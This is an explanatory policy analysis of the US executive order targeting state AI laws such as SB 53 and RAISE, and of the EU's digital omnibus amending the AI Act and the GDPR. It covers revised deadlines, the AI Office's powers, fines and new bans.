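Section 4 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish a review of state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones and those worth referring to the Task Force. The review had to cover at least laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. SB 53 and RAISE are closer to the second kind because they are disclosure laws. A free-speech challenge to them would not depend on any federal AI statute, though a court would have to assess each required disclosure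 separately. The list of onerous laws has no legal force, but Commerce needs it to determine which states should lose broadband money, and the deadline in section 6 can't start without it.

Section 5 of the order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the broadband program Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. These funds are for anything other than building networks. The administration withdrew approval for all such spending in June 2025, and Bullock gives an estimate of more than $21 billion for the funds. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

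The Harvard essay explains that the president can attach a condition to money Congress has appropriated only if Congress has authorised the condition, it relates to the programme's purpose, and it is clear enough for states to know what they are accepting. Legal experts in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) saw a possible breach of the Spending Clause for the same reason. The administration links broadband to AI law by arguing that regulation will slow AI and so reduce demand for fast connections. Brian McGrail, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, finds this inadequate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order*. The administration's case looks weaker still after July, when the Senate deleted the condition that Cruz had attached to new money and asked Congress to approve.

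A state may still give way before any court rules. Bullock cites the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the moratorium fight that small, rural, conservative states need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. If they are right, the threat is least effective against the two states that had passed frontier laws.

Under section 6 of the order, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission was to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the order's most direct tool against laws like SB 53 and RAISE. But the FCC would need a clear delegation from Congress, as Mondaq notes, and its statutes are about communications. The fact that frontier models reach users over a network is a weak basis for FCC authority, because the same is true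 of nearly every other modern service. On 17 December a bipartisan group of 22 states and the District of Columbia told the FCC that such regulation would go far beyond its authority.

**Section 7: the FTC.** The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state law. The theory is that when a state requires a developer to alter a model's truthful output, for example to avoid unequal results between groups, the altered output misleads consumers. Federal law prohibits misleading consumers, so the developer cannot obey both laws, and the state law is preempted. It is doubtful that the altered output would mislead consumers, since a company that adjusts a hiring tool to reduce bias, and says so, has not obviously deceived anybody. Even if the reasoning held, a policy statement would not bind a court. It also would not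 affect the California and New York frontier laws, which don't tell developers to change what their models say.

Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. They could add further exemptions. The exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the Task Force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one, though Bullock reports that some conservative commentators thought such action unrealistic.

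Such a statute could displace SB 53 and RAISE, but Bullock expected Congress not to pass it. Agencies, courts and Congress continued to dispute state AI laws throughout 2026. Section 9, the usual closing section, requires officials to carry out the order consistently with applicable law, so the earlier instructions give them no new powers.

### One rule or many

The administration's case for a single rule starts with cost. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, says varying state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The argument is plausible for rules on hiring software or chatbots, where thousands of small firms may have to follow dozens of definitions. It is less plausible for frontier laws, because their main duties start at $500 million in revenue and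 Cooley thinks one compliance programme can largely serve both California and New York. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both states' deadlines. Laws in more states could change this, and Illinois has already added a third, SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) in May 2025 that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives interstate commerce to the federal government. He has a point about democratic control, because a developer won't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. The Constitution lets Congress solve that problem with a statute, but that doesn't mean nobody may regulate until Congress does. The 2025 moratorium would have had that effect for ten years.

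Supporters of a single federal rule also disagree about which state laws it should replace. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the order, wants federal standards but distinguishes "Colorado-style ideological mandates" from protections such as child safety and transparency. SB 53 resembles the protections it would keep, though perhaps in federal law rather than California's.

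Hochul defended state action in her announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, saying that New York and California were creating a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. Some Republican governors also wanted to keep their powers. Utah's Spencer Cox said that states must help protect children and families, and Florida's Ron DeSantis denied that an executive order could override state law. According to the Harvard essay, states usually acted first in consumer protection, environmental law and financial services, and Congress later chose whether to standardise the rules.

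States can also try different rules and compare the results, which Justice Neil Gorsuch defended in *Ross* as part of their freedom to make "novel social and economic experiments". So far the rules differ little, because New York copied most of its law from California. Illinois offers a better test because, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it will require the independent safety audits that New York dropped, and the same few companies will be subject to all three laws. If auditors in Illinois find failures that those companies left out of their own reports to California and New York, Congress will have evidence about audits that it lacked when it debated the moratorium.

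## November 2025: the Commission proposes the digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two sets of changes to the EU's digital laws. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to give companies more time before the high-risk duties apply. The other proposed amending laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. People use the name "Digital Omnibus" for either proposal or both, which causes confusion because only the AI proposal has become law.

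### The simplification programme

An omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once. The Commission has been producing them since early 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with EU rules. The political case comes largely from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied both digital proposals, cites Draghi's report and one by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta for the view that accumulated rules have sometimes harmed competitiveness. National leaders called for simplification at three summits in 2025, and on 23 October they asked for a digital package. The Commission had been consulting on one since September and presented it on 19 November.

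The Commission numbers its omnibus packages, and the digital one is Omnibus VII, according to the cover note to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). The table draws on The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* and, for Omnibus IV, on Fakti.bg's *Vigenin*.

| Package | Subject | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sustainability reporting and due diligence | In force |
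| II | EU investment instruments | In force |
| III | Common agricultural policy | In force |
| IV | Small mid-caps, digitalisation and common specifications | Parliament has approved the agreed text |
| V | Defence | Political agreement |
| VI | Chemicals | Political agreement |
| VII | Digital | AI part in force; data part awaiting Parliament's position |
| X | Biocidal products | In force |

The Commission expects savings of €13 billion a year from the six packages it proposed between August 2025 and July 2026, together with other simplification measures. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims cumulative savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the digital package. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a higher estimate, €6.055 billion, in the supporting documents. The Commission also advertised savings of €150 billion a year from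 its separate proposal for European Business Wallets, a digital identity tool for companies. According to the European Commission's *Digital package*, this figure assumes every company in the EU uses one.

### The data and privacy proposal

The data proposal, COM(2025) 837, would amend the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as well as EU rules on cookies and on reporting cyber incidents. It would also repeal four other data and platform laws and move parts of them into the Data Act of 2023, according to Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026).

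For AI developers, the most important change concerns training on personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for any use of such data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Relying on legitimate interest normally requires the company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The Commission proposed a new article, first numbered 88c, on using legitimate interest as the basis for developing and running AI. The privacy group noyb interprets the article as a presumption in the company's favour, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. On that reading, a developer could train, without asking, on decades-old social media posts by people who had never been its customers. A separate exception would let developers use some sensitive data, such as health information.

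Noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, objects that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal if a company did it with an AI agent (Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*). This is a real weakness in the drafting, because the article would cover the use of AI for purposes such as personalised advertising as well as training. Developers need a legal basis other than consent to train on data scraped from the web, since they cannot obtain consent from everyone whose name appears in it, but that argument applies only to training.

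The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the article on AI, now numbered 88bis, and added a reference to people's right to object, which critics say the GDPR already guarantees. They also kept the definition of personal data but added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that such data could be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An AI developer that received coded records might therefore be able to treat them as outside the GDPR. Noyb fears that tracking IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR in the same way.

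Other objections concern people's ability to find out how an algorithm has affected them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the Commission's text to four past cases. In one, Uber drivers had used their GDPR right of access to learn how the company's systems affected their work. Under the proposal, an employer could resist such a request by arguing that the worker only wanted evidence for a dispute. The Council's version seems narrower, since its example of abuse is someone sending a series of near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

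The proposal also has critics who want it to go further. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the proposal leaves enforcement to the same authorities that have interpreted the GDPR broadly, and predicts that they will interpret any new exemptions narrowly.

Parliament had still not adopted its position by 24 November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and it can't begin negotiations with the Council until it does. noyb's *Ranking* reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. The existing GDPR rules on AI training therefore still apply in December 2026.

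### How the clock would stop

The AI proposal had to deal with standards that were already late and might be late again. A new fixed date could have turned out to be too early as well, while an open-ended delay would have let the standards bodies decide when the law took effect. The Commission's solution, which became known as "stop the clock", had five steps:

1. The high-risk duties would no longer start automatically in August 2026 and August 2027.
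2. The Commission would check whether companies had adequate support for complying, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
3. Once satisfied, it would adopt a formal decision saying so.
4. The duties would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months after it for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices.
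5. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products if they had not already done so.

For example, if the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 December 2026, the Annex III duties would have started on 1 June 2027 and the Annex I duties on 1 December 2027. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have changed nothing, because the final dates would have arrived before the six- and twelve-month periods ended. The final dates limited the delay to 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products.

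This mechanism had two weaknesses. The proposal did not define "adequate", so the Commission could have started the countdown using only its own guidelines, without any standards. Companies might also have had only six months' notice of the date. The adopted law, in force since July 2026, uses the two final dates instead.

The delay would also exempt more systems indefinitely. The original Act exempted systems sold before a cut-off date, as long as their design stayed the same. The proposal postponed that cut-off along with the start date of the high-risk duties, and clarified that selling one unit in time would exempt every later unit of the same model. A company could therefore launch a CV-sorting system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting those duties.

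Under the proposal, the duty to mark synthetic content would still start on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but systems already on the market by then would have until 2 February 2027. The Commission proposed the extra time because businesses had complained about the cost of adding marking technology to existing products.

### Changes to the duties

**AI literacy.** Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Instead, the Commission and the member states would have to encourage them to do so. The Commission argued that nobody knew what a "sufficient" level of AI literacy was, and that deployers of high-risk systems would still need trained people to oversee those systems. But it also proposed to postpone that oversight duty, so the Act would have imposed no training duty for up to 16 months.

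**Registration.** A provider that considered its Annex III system harmless enough to be exempt would no longer have to enter it in the EU database. The provider would still have to document its reasons and show them to a national authority on request.

The proposal would extend some privileges of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps, companies that are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and stay within a limit on turnover or assets. These companies could use simplified documentation and would face the lower of the two maximum fines. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the main high-risk duties would fall from €15 million to €3 million. The proposal would also let all SMEs, not just the smallest, use a simpler quality management system.

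**Sensitive data.** A company can't easily check whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing applicants' ethnicity. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The proposal dropped the word "strictly" and extended the permission to deployers and to all other AI systems and models. A company would have to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It would also have to restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

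The AI Office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except those related to Annex I products. It would supervise ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, but not a hiring tool that a Spanish company had built on one of those models. It would also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and would assess any of these systems that needed an outside check before sale. The Commission expected the Office to supervise at least 230 systems, plus up to 100 more on platforms, and asked for 53 posts, 15 of which existing staff would fill.

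The proposal left the duties on frontier models almost unchanged, keeping the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the duties to test models and reduce systemic risk. It would, however, remove the Commission's power to make the Code of Practice generally valid across the EU by implementing act. Frontier developers that also sell chatbots would benefit mainly from dealing with one supervisor instead of 27.

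### What the savings estimate counts

The Commission estimated that the AI proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The European Commission sets out the calculation in the staff document:

| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay of high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million |
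| AI Office supervision | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | About €3.7 million |
| Privileges for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The literacy duty accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total, and its value depends on an assumed cost of €1,000 per company. The Commission had asked about costs in a survey of AI Pact signatories, companies that had volunteered to comply with parts of the Act early. Of those that answered, 36 per cent put their extra annual cost at up to €10,000 and 17 per cent at €10,000 to €50,000. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were over-represented and many would train their staff anyway. Lowering the estimate was sensible, but the document does not derive the €1,000 figure from any data. At €200 per company, the saving would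 be about €45 million. The adopted law keeps a weaker literacy duty on companies, which should also reduce the saving.

The 34 per cent figure for the extra cost of complying without standards comes from the same survey. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages for this question are possible only with 15 or 30 answers. A fifth of those companies expected costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The rest gave no figure. Counting the top group at 80 per cent, taking the midpoints of the two ranges, and treating the companies without a figure as expecting no increase gives an average of 34 per cent. Leaving those companies out gives 57 per cent, so the estimate might be too low. However, the Commission also lists this saving as recurring every year, although the delay could last no more than 16 months.

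The estimate covers only costs to companies and public authorities, not the value of the protection people lose when duties are delayed or removed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the whole package one-sided for a similar reason and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

### Objections to the delay

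Businesses and public authorities mostly wanted the delay. In a consultation before the proposal, 77.5 per cent of companies developing AI named the high-risk timetable as their main difficulty. France and Germany also supported the changes to the AI Act. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the extra time, according to Armangau's Euronews report from the day of the proposal, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. CCIA wanted the Commission to go further and raise the compute threshold for systemic risk, though the Commission can do that by delegated act without an omnibus.

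During the consultations, consumer groups, some standards bodies and members of the public had argued against slowing work on the Act, because companies might stop investing in compliance. The delay penalises companies that prepared on time, since they have paid for work that their competitors can now postpone. In November 2026 Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist in the European Parliament, said of omnibus packages in general that constantly revising recent laws makes it harder for companies to plan and invest.

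The TIC Council, which represents testing companies, blamed national governments for being late in naming the authorities that approve testing bodies. Its members earn money from assessing products, but the complaint is accurate and supports a delay for products that need an outside assessment. The case for delay is weaker for duties that depend on neither standards nor testing bodies. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell workers that it is using a high-risk system, yet the proposal postponed this duty along with the rest.

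Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The high-risk duties were supposed to reduce this existing risk from August 2026. EU privacy and discrimination law would still apply to such a decision in the meantime, but the applicant might not find out that an AI system had been involved.

### Objections to weaker duties

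A later start date would only delay companies' obligations, whereas the changes to AI literacy, registration and sensitive data would be permanent. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for Parliament's internal market committee, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to safeguards. A shorter form for small companies is clearly administrative simplification, while ending a duty to register is at least partly a change to safeguards.

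The European consumer organisation BEUC called the package deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of Big Tech. That describes the AI proposal poorly, because it gives several of its privileges only to smaller companies and puts the largest ones under a stronger central supervisor. The description fits the data proposal better, and much of the harshest criticism was about that proposal. Agence Europe's *‘Omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* quotes Noyb, which called the changes to the GDPR "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years".

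The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor made more specific objections to the AI proposal in a joint opinion of January 2026. They supported simplification in principle but wanted to keep the registration duty, the literacy duty on companies and the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data.

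Their case is most convincing on registration, because a regulator can't ask for a provider's reasons if it doesn't know the system exists. On the Commission's own figures, removing this check would save €100 per company and less than €150,000 a year across the EU. The argument about sensitive data is more evenly balanced. The wider permission could help companies find discrimination they would otherwise miss, but many more of them would also hold records of people's ethnicity or health.

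National governments had their own reasons to support a stronger AI Office. Many told the Commission that they lacked the money and specialists to supervise AI and had to compete with private companies for staff.

### Objections to the procedure

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which normally compares a proposal with its alternatives. It said the AI amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews that bypassing the usual assessments and consultations could provoke resistance in Parliament. The Commission did consult, including through a call for evidence in autumn 2025 that drew 513 responses, but the preparation was hurried. In Clubic's interview with the digital rights network EDRi, *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*, the interviewer cites noyb's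 claim that some Commission departments had five working days to review more than 180 pages.

The Commission's reason for skipping the assessment is hard to accept even for the delay, which was the least controversial part of the proposal. The Commission could have compared its conditional start date with a fixed one, or postponed only the duties that depended on standards.

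## July 2026: the omnibus becomes law and resets the timetable

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the final version of the Commission's AI proposal, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on Annex III systems were due to begin. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, and the duties on AI in Annex I products now begin on 2 August 2028. The regulation also bans two uses of AI that the Commission had not proposed to ban and widens the AI Office's powers over AI systems.

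### From the proposal to the deal

Parliament and the Council agreed early on that the high-risk duties should start later. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, according to the legal site Conventus Law, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release on that vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members' main demands included fixed dates and a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. They also wanted lighter AI Act duties for products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

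A dispute over product law delayed the bill. The last scheduled talks, on 28 April, collapsed after 12 hours, although both sides had already accepted the new dates. Foo (2026) reported in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* that some governments and members of Parliament insisted on exempting industries with their own product rules. The maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot, for instance, would then have followed machinery law instead of the AI Act. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak complained that the failure left companies that "did their homework" facing regulatory chaos.

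Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. It removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, kept the other products in, and required the Commission to remove duplicate duties later. Parliament's two lead committees approved the text on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, over seven times as many as in March. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July.

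### Fixed dates

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start after it confirmed that companies had enough support, such as standards, or on final dates if it never did. The adopted law drops the confirmation and keeps only the final dates.

Companies can now plan for a fixed date, but they get the longest delay the Commission proposed even if the standards arrive early. Under the Commission's proposal, the Annex III duties would have started on 1 August 2027 if it had confirmed adequate support on 1 February 2027. That is four months before the date now in force. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless Parliament and the Council change the law a second time. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in due time, but recitals are not binding.

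The table shows the timetable in force in December 2026 under Articles 57, 111 and 113 of the amended AI Act.

| Date | What applies | Date in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the eight original bans, the AI literacy duty (weaker since 27 July 2026) | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties | Same |
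| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, fines for providers of general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over AI systems (wider under the 2026 amendments) | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
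| 2 August 2027 | Full compliance for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Same |
| 2 August 2027 | A regulatory sandbox in operation for every member state | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same |
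| 31 December 2030 | Compliance for AI in the EU's own large databases | Same |

### A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start. Suppose a company begins selling CV-screening software to private employers on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the cut-off. Under recital 39, one lawfully sold copy exempts every later copy of the same type and model. The company could sell the software to thousands more employers in 2031 without a conformity assessment. A competitor that launches on 3 December 2027 has to meet all the duties from the first sale.

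The exemption covers "operators", which under the AI Act include deployers. An employer that buys the older tool would apparently not have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. The bans in Article 5 still apply, so the tool may not infer applicants' emotions from a video interview. EU privacy and discrimination law also still applies.

The company loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design. A security patch should not count, but replacing the tool's language model with a newer one probably would. Retraining the same model every quarter on recent applications is harder to classify. Recital 39 is little help, because one sentence requires the design to remain unchanged and another refers only to significant changes. Hiring software that never changes soon becomes outdated, so many companies will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the exemption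 gives them a reason to delay improvements, including those that would make the tool fairer.

If the company had designed the software for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### AI in products

An AI component makes an Annex I product high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The 2024 definition of a safety component left providers unsure which parts it covered. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that detects a person in a closing lift door would qualify. Software used only for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar functions does not, so software that assigns lifts to floors to cut waiting times would normally be excluded.

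The provider decides what its component is for, so it could label a safety component as something else. Article 6(1b) limits this by treating any component whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever the provider calls it. Another new paragraph excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

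Machinery has moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained cars and aircraft. The AI Act's high-risk duties therefore no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must use a delegated act to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, on subjects such as data quality, human oversight, quality management and incident reports. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the duties on other Annex I products. Factory workers should get similar protection under a different law if the Commission meets that date, but if it is late, some of the AI Act's requirements will have no equivalent for machinery, and the regulation provides no fallback.

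Makers of the other Section A products may also get some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify AI Act duties that it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit them only if the overall level of protection stays the same. A medical device maker that already runs a strict risk management system might then have less to do under the AI Act, but it cannot know how much less until the Commission acts.

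The regulation also deals with the shortage of testing bodies. Organisations already approved to test products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for now if the authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body can seek approval under both laws with one application if the product law provides for it. Article 43 now makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the maker to use an outside tester. The maker can still assess its own product if the product law allows that and it has applied harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements.

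### Registration and sandboxes

Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's plan to end registration for systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk. Providers must still enter such a system in the EU database and state which exemption they rely on. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Regulators lose little from the shorter form, because they can still find the system and ask for the full assessment. Journalists and campaigners lose more, because they can consult the database but have no right to demand the assessment.

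Member states have an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to get a regulatory sandbox running, alone or with other countries. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. Outside the sandboxes, makers of Section A products can now test high-risk AI in real conditions before selling it, which the 2024 Act allowed only for providers of Annex III systems. For cars, aircraft and machinery, each member state decides whether to allow such tests, and those that do must first adopt rules for them and notify the Commission.

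### AI literacy and sensitive data

The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but states that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A company that offers its recruiters a suitable course on the limits of its screening tool would probably comply even if some of them learned little. The Commission had proposed to remove the duty from companies and leave governments to encourage AI literacy. The final version keeps some responsibility with employers, who decide whether staff have time for training.

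The Commission had also wanted to relax the test for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. Article 4a restores the words "strictly necessary" but, as the Commission proposed, extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, a city that uses software to score permit applications could check whether it disadvantages an ethnic minority, under the safeguards that the 2024 Act set for providers of high-risk systems.

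Article 4a already applies, so a provider can correct biases well before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. But only providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, since the article gives everyone else permission and expressly creates no obligation for them.

With these changes, Parliament and the Council addressed much of the criticism that the EU's data protection authorities made in January 2026. The final law keeps the strict test for sensitive data. It also keeps registration and an AI literacy duty on companies, though both are weaker than in the 2024 Act.

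### A small mid-cap with €140 million in turnover

Small mid-caps can now use simplified technical documentation, and authorities must take their interests into account when setting penalties. Their largest benefit is Article 99(6a), under which some of their fines are limited to the lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover. For a company in this category with an annual turnover of €140 million, the maximum fines are:

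| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 99(3)) | €35 million | 7% = €9.8 million | €35 million |
| Main high-risk and transparency duties (Article 99(4)) | €15 million | 3% = €4.2 million | €4.2 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information (Article 99(5)) | €7.5 million | 1% = €1.4 million | €1.4 million |

Without the new paragraph, the company's maximum fine under Article 99(4) would be €15 million. The first row shows no reduction because Article 99(6a) does not cover banned practices, as *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, also notes.

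This omission produces a steep jump in the maximum fine. Small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower cap for every kind of breach, so one with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €2.8 million for a banned practice. Once it grows into a small mid-cap, its maximum rises to €35 million, a quarter of a year's turnover for the company in the table. According to Recital 6, the reason for helping small mid-caps at all is to smooth the transition out of the smaller category. Even if the legislators wanted full deterrence for the worst practices, it is hard to see why a slightly smaller company should face so much less of it.

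### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system if one company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The 2024 Act already gave the Office powers over such systems, but both that Act and the Commission's proposal applied only when a single provider had developed both. Including the whole group stops a developer from changing its regulator by moving a chatbot into a subsidiary. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, or that qualify as such services themselves.

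National authorities keep several kinds of system that run on the provider's own model:

- AI related to Annex I products
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

National authorities also supervise most deployers. If a Belgian bank uses a chatbot from OpenAI to help assess loan applications, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a Belgian authority supervises the bank. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

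Articles 75a to 75d set out what happens in an investigation. The AI Office can ask for information informally or demand it by formal decision. It can order a company to give access to an AI system, explain how it works and preserve documents. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's approval for an inspection, the judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.

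If the Office finds a problem, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the Office can close the case by making them binding. Otherwise the Office can order changes and impose a fine. To enforce an order, it can add a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the financial penalties.

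The AI Office can fine companies for some breaches that national authorities are not required to fine. Article 75c lets it impose the middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, for breaches of any applicable provision, including provisions not listed in Article 99. The Office can therefore apparently fine a provider under its supervision for neglecting AI literacy, a breach for which the Act sets no amount at national level.

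Some high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision need an outside check before sale. The Office is responsible for this check but must have notified bodies carry it out, and the provider pays. For AI built into a large platform, the first check is the risk assessment and audit already required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These arrangements reduce the Office's workload. Under the regulation, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU's annual budget, so it may not have enough staff to use its new powers.

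### The duties on frontier models

The omnibus did not change the duties on providers of general-purpose models. It amended only Article 56(6) of Chapter V, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to make a code generally valid across the EU. It still assesses whether a code is adequate and must publish the result, and providers can still rely on a code that passes. According to Recital 41, formal approval was not strictly necessary because the codes have limited legal effect.

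The presumption of systemic risk still starts at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can still change that threshold by delegated act. Articles 53 and 55 are unchanged.

One change outside Chapter V could affect frontier developers. Article 25(4) now expressly covers companies that supply an AI model for use in someone else's high-risk system. They must agree in writing with that system's provider what information, technical access and other help they will give. Breaches of this duty can now be fined under Article 99, by up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A start-up that builds hiring software on a frontier model will therefore have a stronger claim to know the model's limits, but not before December 2027, because the regulation postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules.

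### Two new bans

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned certain AI systems that generate or alter sexual content. One ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Parliament insisted on both bans during the negotiations, although the bill's main purpose was to reduce companies' obligations.

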